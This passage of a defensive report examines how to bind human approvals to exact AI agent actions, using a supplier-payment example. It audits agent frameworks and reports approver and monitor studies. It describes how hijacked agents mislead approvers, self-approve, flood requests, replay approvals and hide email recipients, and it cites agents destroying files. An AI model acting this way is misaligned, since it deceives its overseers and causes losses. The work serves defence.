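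The company and the bank can each still protect the facts they control. The company checks its budget and permits in one transaction, and the bank checks the account balance when it processes the order. Neither check covers the time between them. If a manager withdraws an approval after the executor has committed the payment, revoking the permit has no effect, and the company has to ask the bank to cancel the order.

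## Tying a person's approval to one exact action

Even if the executor matches the digest and makes every check in one transaction, the company can still lose 48,000 euros if the approvals behind the permit are invalid. The agent might have answered the approval request in a manager's place, or a manager might have approved a different payment from the one that ran.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala et al., October 2026) proposes a two-part test for approvals. An approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs.

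The first part comes from two-factor login. A password and a one-time code count as two factors only if stealing one doesn't help an attacker get the other, so they act as one factor when a user types both into the same fake website. An agent that asks "Shall I pay? Reply yes" in its own chat has the same weakness, because anyone who can write in that chat can answer, including the agent. Kodathala and colleagues take real cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which testers played the attackers. In one, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both answers came from the outsider who had requested it. In another, two agents rightly distrusted an email but checked it by asking the account that might have been hijacked.

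European payment law offers a precedent for tying approval to one exact action. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 requires "dynamic linking" for remote payments. Each authentication code is valid for only one amount and one payee, the payer sees both while authenticating, and changing either invalidates the code. Without this link, a code that proved only that the customer was present could be used to send money to anyone.

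The amount and payee describe a bank transfer fairly well, but an agent may also send emails, delete files or run programs. An email, for example, can have a second recipient in the BCC field. Kodathala and colleagues therefore extend the rule to every argument of the action.

### Seven properties of a sound approval

They break the test down into seven properties:

| Property | What it requires | What could happen to the invoice without it |
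|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | The agent cannot read, forge, answer, replay or dress up the approval | The agent approves its own payment |
| Effect binding | The approver's signature covers the digest of the action that runs | An approval for one account releases money to another |
| Freshness and single use | Each approval expires and causes at most one execution | The company pays twice |
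| Trusted rendering | Trusted code draws the card from the action, and different actions give different cards | A manager approves something other than what the card showed |
| Non-repudiation | A third party can verify the signature using only the approver's public key | The company cannot prove to an auditor whose key approved the payment |
| Scope integrity | A standing permission covers only what the approver left open | Permission to pay one supplier extends to another |
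| Flood resistance | The agent cannot get approval by asking again and again | A tired manager approves the thirtieth request |

Independence depends on what the agent can reach. Kodathala and colleagues define this as everything the agent controls: its memory, its tools, every channel it reads or writes, the machine it runs on and any credential stored there. They then require that, for every attacker who controls exactly those things,

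Pr(an action runs that the approver did not authorise) ≈ 0

where authorising an action means approving it directly or approving a standing permission that covers it. A passkey on a manager's phone can meet this condition, while the same passkey on the agent's own machine cannot. The kind of factor is irrelevant if the agent can get at it.

Even a design with all seven properties cannot stop an honest approver from agreeing to a harmful payment that the card displays accurately, such as one to a fraudster's account listed in the supplier register.

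### The invoice in a reference gateway

To test these properties, Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up), which combines the roles of tool proxy, policy service and executor. None of its ingredients is new, as they acknowledge. It would handle the invoice like this:

1. The agent calls `pay_supplier` and may add an explanation in its own words.
2. The gateway turns the call into a descriptor, Δ, which contains the function, every argument with its type, all payees, the agent, the session and an expiry time. It computes *h* = SHA-256(*C*(Δ)), where *C* is the canonical form. The explanation is not part of Δ.
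3. The policy requires approval, so the gateway stores Δ and gives the agent only an identifier for the pending request.
4. A manager opens the approval page, which the gateway serves straight to the manager's phone. The page shows a card drawn from the stored Δ.
5. The manager agrees, and the phone signs a challenge computed from *h*.
6. The gateway verifies the signature with the manager's registered public key and keeps it as a receipt.
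7. The agent repeats its request with the identifier. In one indivisible step the gateway marks the approval as used, and it then runs the stored Δ.

If the agent sends the arguments again in the last step and their digest differs from *h*, the gateway refuses to run the action. Even if the digests match, the gateway uses its own stored copy, so nothing the agent writes after the approval reaches the bank.

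The phone signs this challenge:

*c* = SHA-256(*C*(version, *h*, *id*, *n*, *g*))

Here *id* identifies the approval, *n* is a single-use number and *g* is the digest of any standing permission that the manager grants at the same time. Because the canonical form separates the fields, two different sets of values cannot produce the same bytes.

The protocol has one approver per action, so the 48,000 euro invoice also needs a rule for combining two approvals (see The two-person rule). If a company's executor is a separate program, ASU can issue a short-lived signed token, much like the permit, instead of running the action itself.

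A manager who approves a payment can also tick "allow similar", which creates a standing permission for one function in one session. The gateway writes the permission and keeps every argument at its approved value, except that it can let an amount vary up to a cap and free text vary up to a set length. The payee's account always stays fixed. The permission also has an expiry time and limits on the number of uses and the total amount. When the agent's recent actions together cross a threshold, the gateway requires a new approval, even if a standing permission would otherwise cover the action.

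All this takes little computing time. On a laptop, the gateway typically took 3.5 milliseconds to answer a call that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify a passkey signature, not counting network delay or time spent waiting for the manager.

### What the approver sees

For the invoice, a card in ASU's style might look like this:

```
PAY 48,000.00 EUR to "DE89370400440532013000"

Risk note:     first payment to this account
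arg.supplier:  "S-118"
arg.invoice:   "2026-0917"
Expires:       14:05 UTC

Agent's explanation (UNTRUSTED, may be false)
  Routine monthly payment. The supplier has confirmed its new account.
```

Everything above the explanation comes from the stored payment. The agent writes the explanation, and a hijacked agent will write whatever gets the payment approved. An agent that hasn't been hijacked can also be wrong if a false notice of new bank details has misled it. A manager who relies on the explanation approves the agent's description, but the bank carries out the stored payment, which may not match it. The label matters most on a screen like this one, where a reassuring sentence appears just below a warning.

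Kodathala and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that has to email a report to the user's boss. The compromised agent adds a hidden copy to another address and describes the rest of the email accurately. If the agent writes the card, the approver sees nothing wrong, but a card generated from the stored call lists both recipients in its title.

An agent can still shape the card through the values it supplies, even when the card is drawn from the action. ASU therefore puts values in quotation marks with their types, makes invisible characters visible, shortens very long values with a warning, and lists every payee or recipient in the title. Argument names that the agent chose always have the prefix "arg.", so they cannot be mistaken for the card's own labels. Each call may contain only one amount and one currency, so the amount on the card is the amount the gateway pays. An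 automated test checks that different digests always produce different cards.

The card also labels the agent's claim about where a request came from. An agent may report that a user asked for a payment when nobody did, and the gateway cannot verify the report. A policy that skips approval for requests "from a user" therefore lets the agent decide when to ask for approval.

ASU hides the explanation until the approver opens it, and one variant omits it. Whether the explanation does harm depends on who reads it (see What approvers catch and how many requests they can handle).

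### What a passkey signs

A passkey is a signing key that a phone or computer holds for one website, which stores the matching public key. To log someone in, the website sends a challenge, normally a random number. The user unlocks the device, for example with a fingerprint, and the device signs the challenge together with the website's address. ASU uses *c* as the challenge, so an ordinary passkey can sign a payment without special software on the phone.

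The phone receives *c*, a 256-bit string, and cannot recover the payee or amount from it, so it does not display the payment it is signing. The manager sees the card on the web page and then a standard request to use the passkey. If the page showed the card for a 900 euro payment but passed on the challenge for the 48,000 euro one, the phone would still produce a valid signature. The gateway would pay 48,000 euros, and the receipt would prove that the manager's key had approved that payment.

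The agent cannot cause such a mismatch, because the gateway rejects the agent's token at every step of the approval. However, someone who controlled the gateway's website could cause one. A signing device that showed the payee and amount on its own screen before signing would remove the need to trust the website, but passkeys do not provide such a device.

Confirming on a phone still has two advantages over confirming on the agent's machine. An attacker who takes over the machine does not get the phone, and an outsider can verify the phone's signature. Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the second device, but they never tampered with the machine's display in their experiments.

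A signature shows who approved an action only if the key that made it was registered to the right person. If a new finance manager has no passkey yet and the gateway accepts the first one that anybody registers in the manager's name, the agent can register its own and approve its own payments. ASU accepts a first passkey only with a one-time token that reaches the manager through a channel the agent can't access. If the agent reads company email, a colleague could deliver the token in person instead of emailing it.

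IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual proposal and not a standard, also keeps the approver's key from the operator, so the operator can arrange an approval but cannot forge one. The draft warns that checking a receipt offline cannot prove that no other executor has used the same approval.

### How agent frameworks handle approval

Peiran Wang, Ying Li and Yuan Tian found some form of approval during operation in 15 of 21 production agent systems, according to Kodathala and colleagues. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software libraries on which developers build agents, to find out what an approval step provides by default. They ran nine of them with a stand-in for the model, so that a model's behaviour would not affect the results, and only read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. Two runtimes each have two ways to ask a person for approval, so the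 audit produced twelve rows of results.

For binding, they asked whether anyone could change an action after its approval. An approver who edits the amount before agreeing is doing something legitimate and did not count. A runtime passed if neither someone able to resume the paused agent nor someone able to write to its stored state could change what ran. It failed if permission to resume was enough. They could measure this in eight rows:

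| Result | Runtime |
|---|---|
| Passed (3) | OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's approval function, Model Context Protocol |
| Partial (1) | Google ADK |
| Failed (4) | LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI, CrewAI's pre-call hook |

The OpenAI software ties each approval to one fixed set of arguments and rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ. Google's software resisted all five mismatched confirmations, but someone with access to its session store could still change the arguments. LangGraph and Agno run whatever arguments are in the stored conversation when the agent resumes, and Pydantic AI takes them from a message history that the caller supplies. In CrewAI, later code can change what earlier code approved. Kodathala and colleagues rate this as a minor gap.

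*Loopjacking* (Arun Kumar, 2026) reported the Agno failure in versions up to 3.0.9, but Kodathala and colleagues found the same behaviour in 3.0.10 and in 3.1.3, the latest release they tested. Updating just past the reported range would therefore not have protected a company.

Approvals were not consistently limited to a single use. In five rows, the runtime accepted a used approval again after someone restored an earlier state of the run. These approvals had no single-use number or expiry time of their own. In two other rows, the runtime avoided the problem by asking for approval again on every call.

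The authors could measure flooding in seven rows, none of which limited repeated requests. In five runtimes, a single model turn produced 20 pending approvals. The authors also judged that no runtime produced a record that a third party could verify, because the approvals were unsigned flags in the agent's stored state. They based this judgement on documentation and code, since no experiment could settle it.

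The audit covers what each runtime provides, and a careful team can add much of what is missing. For example, it could store each approval with a single-use number and let only a trusted service resume the agent. But if the approval code runs inside the agent's own process, the agent can reach it no matter how well the approval is bound to the action's arguments. Kodathala and colleagues treat this as a consequence of the design and leave it out of their counts. They did not test Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, so their results provide little evidence about these widely used coding agents.

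### The formal proof and its assumptions

An audit can find a missing protection, but passing a set of tests does not rule out an attack, so Kodathala and colleagues modelled ASU in Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols. The analyst writes the protocol as a set of rules and each claim about it as a lemma. Tamarin then tries to prove each lemma for any number of sessions or find an attack that breaks it. In this model, the fully hostile agent also sees every signature and can send any message to the gateway.

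The central lemma states that

Executed(Δ, *id*) ⇒ Approved(Δ, *id*) at an earlier time

so an action runs under an approval only if a person has approved that same action. Tamarin proved it under three assumptions. Dropping any one of them produced an attack:

| Assumption | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The approver decides from the trusted part of the card | The agent describes a payment of 5 to a known person, and the approver agrees to a payment of 500 to an attacker |
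| Only the holder of the device can register an approver's first key | The agent registers a key and approves its own calls |
| The approval page shows the card that matches the challenge | The page shows one action and the phone signs another |

The claim that the manager agreed to the payment needs all three assumptions. The claim that the manager's key signed this exact payment needs only the second, about registration, and the claim that an approval causes at most one execution needs none. If the company later takes a manager to court over the 48,000 euros, the receipt will prove which key signed the payment, but both sides can still argue about what was on the screen.

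The same tool found the expected flaws in weaker designs. A one-time code or a "yes" in the agent's chat did not guarantee that the person had approved the action that ran. When Kodathala and colleagues replaced the passkey with a shared-key code, every property still held except the ability to prove the approval to a third party. All 53 lemmas across the seven models gave the expected result, which for the weaker designs was often that an attack existed.

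The proof covers a model of the protocol, not the roughly 5,600 lines of Python that implement the gateway. It assumes that nobody can find two actions with the same digest and that different actions always produce different cards. It also does not cover free text that a standing permission leaves open.

### Three existing designs

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 16 September 2025. It addresses the assumption in payment systems that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. The merchant signs the contents of the order, called the checkout. The user then sees the checkout on a "trusted surface", a screen whose software must not use a language model, and signs two mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Both mandates contain a hash of that checkout,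 so neither can be used for a different one.

The user can also sign a permission in advance that sets limits on the order, and leave. The agent then signs the final order with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check the order against those limits. The specification forbids the agent from presenting the same permission again unless a merchant or payment company rejected the earlier attempt. A hostile agent would ignore that rule, so the companies that accept the permission need to keep their own record of its use.

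In tests on the reference software, Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2 rejected every attempt to break the binding, but that there were gaps in the parts around the binding. The sample approval card shows a name that the merchant chose, while the signature covers the merchant's identifier, so two different payees can look the same. An overall budget also works only if whoever installs the software keeps a running total.

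The signed mandates also serve as evidence in a dispute. UCP's *ap2 mandates*, which fits them into a wider shopping protocol, requires the canonical form because somebody may need to verify a mandate months later, after it has passed through several systems.

Microsoft's design is more general and specifies an approval protocol for any kind of action. It is set out in ADR 0030, a design document for the Agent Governance Toolkit, whose packages check an agent's actions before they run. Kodathala and colleagues report that the approval covers a digest of the whole action, works once and fails closed, and that a language model's output cannot stand in for a human approval. They call it the strongest outside design they tested. However, the approver does not sign anything, and the software let the researchers open 50 pending requests because it leaves limits to the surrounding application. It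 also wrote three of five sample decimal numbers differently from the canonical standard, so a checker in another programming language would refuse legitimate actions. Sending amounts in whole cents avoids this problem.

Model Context Protocol elicitation does much less. It lets a tool server question the user through the agent's own program, called the client. In the 28 July version of Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the user can accept, decline or dismiss the question, but nothing in the answer identifies an action. When Kodathala and colleagues had a server ask about two different payments, the client received identical requests, and both payments went ahead after the user accepted. The protocol passed the audit's binding test only because the server keeps the arguments, so nobody can change them afterwards. The user may still never have seen them. The client also received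 the question's text unaltered, including invisible characters and wording that imitated trusted labels.

According to the documentation for the Model Context Protocol's Python software, a client that is an agent may generate the response to an *elicitation* request itself, so the answer may not come from a person.

| Property | AP2 | ADR 0030 | Elicitation by form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | Yes, through the trusted surface | Left to the application | No |
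| Effect binding | Yes | Yes | No, the answer names no action |
| Single use | One checkout per signed order; advance permissions need a record of use | Yes | Not applicable |
| Trusted rendering | Required, but the sample card falls short | Left to the application | No |
| Non-repudiation | Yes | No, the approver does not sign | No |
| Scope integrity | Yes, if someone totals the spending | No standing permissions | No standing permissions |
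| Flood resistance | Not tested | Left to the application | No |

Elicitation has a second mode, in which the server sends the user to a web address outside the client. The specification requires this mode for passwords and payment credentials. The client must show the full address, ask before opening it, and open it in a way that keeps the page's contents from the client and the model. A payments company could use this mode to send a manager to an approval page like ASU's. "Accept" would mean only that the manager agreed to open the link, so the gateway would still have to wait for the signature.

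Anyone who has the link can forward it, so the server must verify who opens the page. In the specification's example of connecting an account, the person who completes the process must be the one who started it. For a payment, however, the clerk who gave the agent the invoice should not approve the payment, so the approval page has to identify the managers itself.

For supplier payments, ADR 0030 is the best starting point of the three. AP2 needs a merchant that signs its orders, but most suppliers email an invoice. A company that starts from Microsoft's design would have to add the approvers' signatures, a card that the agent cannot influence, and a limit on how many requests can wait at once.

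## What approvers catch and how many requests they can handle

A signed approval ties a manager's key to one exact payment, but requiring one stops a fraud only if the manager notices something wrong and refuses to sign. Kodathala and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on this with their ASU gateway. They used language models and simulated approvers, which are programs that decide by fixed rules and assumed error rates, and had no human participants. The results indicate how much a card reveals to an approver who reads it, but they are not evidence of how often a busy finance manager would catch a fraud.

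### Simulated approvers

In the main test, a hijacked agent requested an attacker's action while describing the action the user had asked for. Kodathala and colleagues built 609 such cases from the tasks and attacks in AgentDojo. One simulated approver compared the approval card with the user's task. When the agent wrote the card, 54% of the attacks succeeded. When the gateway generated the card from the stored action, 3% succeeded, all through actions the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. Because the cases reuse only 26 attacks, the 95% intervals are wide, at 42 to 65% and 0 to 11%.

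A second simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen. ASU's better card made no difference to this approver, and 54% of the attacks still succeeded, because the card includes the explanation in a labelled box. Without the box, the rate fell to 5%. This follows almost directly from how the researchers defined the approver, but it also shows that labelling text as untrusted doesn't protect an approver who trusts it anyway.

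Leaving out details also has a drawback. A third simulated approver read only the prominent parts of a card and sometimes overlooked a difference. When the card listed only the payee and amount, 20% of attacks got past this approver, compared with 6% with the full card. The short card didn't show an email's text or its extra recipient.

Attacks made after approval did not depend on whether anyone was paying attention. In scripted tests, changing the arguments or reusing an old approval worked every time when the approval did not name a specific action, and never worked against ASU.

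Flooding did depend on attention. A simulated agent that kept asking always succeeded when the gateway set no limits. ASU allows one waiting request per session and six calls a minute, and it locks the agent out after three refusals. With these limits on, flooding still succeeded in 45 to 60% of trials. An approver who overlooks an attack with probability *p* each time lets at least one of *n* attempts through with probability

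1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.2 and three attempts, this is 49%. Limits on requests reduce *n*, but only a better card or a more careful approver reduces *p*.

A trusted confirmation on the agent's own machine, whose display no attack affected, gave the same result as a phone in 137 of 140 comparisons. The other three differed because only the phone version offered the "allow similar" option. That option cut one attack's success rate from 20% to zero for the approver who reads the prominent parts of the card, but raised it from 30% to 70% for a careless approver, because one careless tick also approved the later uses.

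### Language models reading the same cards

Kodathala and colleagues then gave 15 current language models from nine companies the approver's job. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. The models refused 30% of the attacks when given only the agent's description, and 98% when given the card drawn from the action. Even the weakest model refused 90% when given the card.

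The low figure is a poor measure of how careful the models were, because the agent's description often contained no sign of the problem. For the emailed report with a hidden copy to an outsider, all 15 models approved the action when shown the description but refused it when shown the card. One justified its approval by noting that the action matched the user's request exactly. By contrast, the models caught 96% of lookalike web addresses from the description, because the agent had repeated the suspicious address in it. With the card, they did worst on plausible substitutions, refusing 88% of them. This group could include a payment to the wrong account at a familiar bank.

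The card also led the models to refuse harmless requests. They refused 16% of these when they read the card, but none when they read the agent's description. Most of the refusals were an artefact of the experiment. The researchers had replaced the text of messages with placeholders, which appeared on the card but not in the description, and the models cited a placeholder as the reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%. A real card could cause similar refusals if it showed something approvers did not recognise, such as an internal supplier code.

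The agent's explanation did no harm for these models. Removing it from the card changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. It is unclear from these experiments whether people would behave more like the models or more like the simulated approver who believed the agent. A company loses little by leaving the explanation off the card until someone has tested how it affects managers.

### People reading approval screens

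*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with people. It studies attacks in which a permitted step completes something the user has forbidden. A card for a single action cannot reveal this kind of attack. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the totals. A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request appears harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

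The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one of four screens. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them malicious, for 960 decisions in all. The first screen had a short description of the action, and the second added the exact arguments. The third also gave the user's original instruction and a complete log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but combined them into a statement of the consequence, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It did not say whether this broke the user's rule.

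| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The comparison between the last two screens isolates the effect of arranging those facts better, and it provides only weak evidence of a benefit. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The analysis was not preregistered. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, participants made seven unsafe approvals out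 of 30 with each screen.

The volunteers probably caught more unsafe requests than they would have at work. Someone who sees a malicious request every other time stays suspicious, whereas a finance manager may see hundreds of genuine invoices before a false one. Even so, the volunteers with the best screen approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Software can stop some of these requests before anyone reads them. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent used to make each new one and compares the result with the user's instruction. In 240 malicious runs with two small open models, unauthorised actions fell from 110 to 13 when the monitor could block them. The agents also completed eight fewer legitimate runs out of 240. The monitor needs a complete record of what the agent did. When part of the record was missing, blocking every uncertain case reduced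 the completion rate for legitimate work to 76.7%.

### How attention wears off

The largest study of human approvers comes from Anthropic, which sells an automated alternative to them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a research vendor hired 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

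These testers did much worse than the volunteers in the consequence study, who refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the worst screen. The volunteers only had to judge requests, half of which were bad, while the testers were trying to write software and met one bad command among many good ones. The testers' situation is closer to ordinary work with an agent, but they were in an artificial environment where a mistake would not damage their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a manager with 48,000 euros at stake.

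Anthropic reports that, in everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. This doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans come up rarely and describe something users care about, while permission prompts come by the dozen.

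Users also switch the prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they deal with such requests. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after finding that the requests were always similar. Another described reading nothing when a delivery was due in three hours.

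The participants volunteered and reported on their own behaviour, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. Salerno and colleagues conclude from the interviews that a long series of approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline. Software that learns from past approvals and starts granting similar requests by itself would then repeat decisions that people made because they were tired or rushed. For the invoice company, 200 quick approvals of one supplier are a poor reason to raise that supplier's automatic limit.

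Asking people to write their own rules in advance does not necessarily help. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants who could set rules beforehand mostly chose "ask me", then approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked. Letting participants set rules blocked less than asking them to approve each action or letting a model decide.

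In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that destroyed, altered or leaked files, or that had flaws which would allow it. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched off prompts or approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not reveal what the command would do (some reports had both problems). For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The reports are useful for seeing how review fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because people rarely report successes.

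### Letting a model approve

If people approve almost everything, a model could take over the routine decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a model that does this in March, and the company made it the default for most individual and team subscriptions in August.

Actions that only read files go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the current project, which the user can undo. The approver checks the rest in two steps. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking, then reconsiders more slowly whatever it flagged. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read, so neither the agent's arguments nor instructions planted in those documents reach it directly.

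In Anthropic's tests, the two steps together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff. They missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had done something dangerous that the user had not authorised. That is about nine actions, so the rate is a rough estimate. The first step alone missed 6.6% of these cases but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the branches" has not clearly agreed to delete branches that colleagues share, and a clerk who tells the payments agent to "clear this month's invoices" has not approved a payment of 48,000 euros.

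In the study with paid testers, the automatic approver blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and they blocked only six that it had allowed. Anthropic chose the commands and sells the product, but the choice of commands alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The error rate depends heavily on the test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked the approver, and Anthropic then strengthened it. The strengthened version missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the approver missed 81% in a test on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, partly because it never examined file edits, which made up many of the risky changes. A company would have to test such a model on supplier invoices to know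 how well it handles them.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that models cannot replace human approvers, because a user's request is rarely precise enough to settle every later decision and some of the missing information exists only in the user's head. None of the 21 production systems they examined in April 2026 relied on a model to check actions against the user's intention. Anthropic's change of default has since weakened this evidence. The argument about missing information still holds, and the errors about consent in Anthropic's tests illustrate it.

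Anthropic's approver also returns the decision to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the company still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems. A 48,000 euro payment should also get personal review, and a model's agreement should not count as one of the two approvals.

### The arithmetic of 6,000 requests

Suppose a larger company's agents make 6,000 requests a day, and an approver needs two minutes to compare a request with the invoice and the supplier's record. The daily work is

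hours = requests × share escalated × approvers per request × minutes ÷ 60

| Who reviews what | Calculation | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| One person reviews every request | 6,000 × 1 × 1 × 2 ÷ 60 | 200 |
| One person reviews the 2% that the policy escalates | 6,000 × 0.02 × 1 × 2 ÷ 60 | 4 |
| Two people review the same 2% | 6,000 × 0.02 × 2 × 2 ÷ 60 | 8 |

Reviewing every request would take 25 people eight hours each, with each person judging 240 requests. Even at 16 seconds per request, the pace of the volunteers with the shortest screen, the review would take 27 hours of work, and those volunteers approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

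With 2% escalated, 120 requests remain. If the same two managers handle all of them, each spends four hours a day on approvals and has handled more than 50 requests before the morning is over. If six managers share the 240 decisions (two per request), each makes 40 and spends 80 minutes. Anthropic's figures come from developers and shell commands, so 50 is not a firm limit for invoices, but spreading the work is an easy precaution. A second approver doubles the hours spent but adds less protection if both approvers make the same mistakes (see The two-person rule).

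The two minutes cover only ordinary requests. Confirming new bank details by telephone can take 15 minutes, or fail because nobody answers. The Amazon Web Services guidance page *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* therefore tells companies to set a time limit for every approval and name a substitute reviewer. If nobody responds in time, the system should normally block the action.

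False alarms from an automatic approver add to people's workload. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, it would wrongly stop about 24 of the 6,000 requests. At the 16% rate that the language models reached on the ASU cards, it would wrongly stop about 960, and people would need 32 hours to review them.

### Sorting requests by the damage they can do

Cutting 200 hours to four depends on choosing the right 2%. AWS recommends letting an agent read data without approval, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and setting stricter conditions for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. To decide how much review a request needs, a company can consider whether it can undo the action, how much money or data is involved, and how many people, accounts or later actions it affects.

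| Request by the payments agent | Can the company undo it? | Size | Reach | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Nothing to undo | None | One document | Runs alone |
| Prepare a draft payment | Yes, by deleting it | None yet | One invoice | Runs alone |
| Pay 900 euros to a registered supplier | Rarely | Small | One supplier | Runs alone |
| Pay 12,000 euros | Rarely | Medium | One supplier | One approver |
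| Pay 48,000 euros | Rarely | Large | One supplier | Two approvers |
| Propose new bank details for a supplier | Yes, until the next payment | None | Every later payment to that supplier | Two approvers, after a call to the supplier |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong. Changing an account number moves no money, so a rule based only on the amount would let the change through.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and interviewees distinguished deletions they could undo from those they could not. The researchers suggest that the prompt should state whether the company can reverse the action. In 40% of the incidents where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether anyone had recovered the files, the loss was permanent.

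Making more actions reversible also reduces the number of prompts. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. An agent cannot undo reading a secret, so the system still prompts the user before an agent opens sensitive files. A payments team can similarly have the agent batch the day's small payments for one person to review before they go to the bank.

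AWS insists that fixed rules do the sorting, because text in an invoice could mislead a model. A model's assessment can be used as long as the rules check it. AWS also says that each standing permission should cover a specific command, set of arguments or resource. Standing permissions for the riskiest actions should be renewed regularly or not granted at all.

The AWS guidance conflicts with the ASU experiments on whether reviewers should see the agent's chain of reasoning. AWS recommends showing it and treats a request that shows only the proposed action as a mistake. The reasoning can help a reviewer understand an honest agent, but a hijacked agent can write reasoning that misleads the reviewer. For a supplier payment, the reviewer is helped in both cases by seeing the invoice, the supplier's payment history and the date its bank details last changed, taken from the company's own records.

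Sorting goes wrong in two directions. Each additional 1% of requests that the rules escalate adds 60 a day, or two hours for every approver required. Requests that the rules wrongly treat as harmless cost nothing until one of them is an attack, and then nobody is there to stop it. If the rules send a share *s* of the dangerous requests to people, and people catch a share *c* of those, the company stops

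*s* × *c*

of them. Reviewing everything makes *s* equal to 1 but lowers *c*, because the approvers tire. With the catch rates from Anthropic's study, 5% for tired testers and 17% for fresh ones, sorting stops more attacks as long as *s* is above 5 ÷ 17, or about 29%. Both results would be poor, however. At these rates, even perfect sorting would stop only one dangerous request in six, so the company would also need a better card and rules that block known dangers outright.

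Kodathala and colleagues simulated the same trade-off with an approver who grows less careful with every prompt. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system never asked for approval, 35% when it asked about every action, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. In that last case, the main weakness shifted from the approver to the sorting rules, because 25 of the 31 percentage points came from actions that the rules had let through without a prompt. The ranking of the three policies depends on how quickly the approver is assumed to tire, so the results do not establish which policy is best.

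An attacker who knows the rules will also try to stay in the lowest tier. In the scripted tests, splitting a payment always succeeded unless the policy also limited the total (see Between the check and the execution).

To find out what the rules miss, the company has to check some of the requests that nobody reviewed. Checking a random 60 a day takes two hours. If a sample contains no dangerous requests, a statistical rule of thumb estimates the upper limit on their true share by dividing three by the sample size. After one day without a dangerous request, that limit is 5%. After 20 such days, the sample has grown to 1,200 and the limit has fallen to 0.25%, so about 15 of the 5,880 requests that run without approval each day could still be dangerous.

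## The two-person rule

Company policy requires two managers to approve the 48,000 euro invoice, so one manager's approval cannot release the money, even if that manager is dishonest, has been deceived or has lost control of a phone. The second manager is less certain to catch honest mistakes, because two people looking at the same screen can easily overlook the same thing.

### From missile silos to office software

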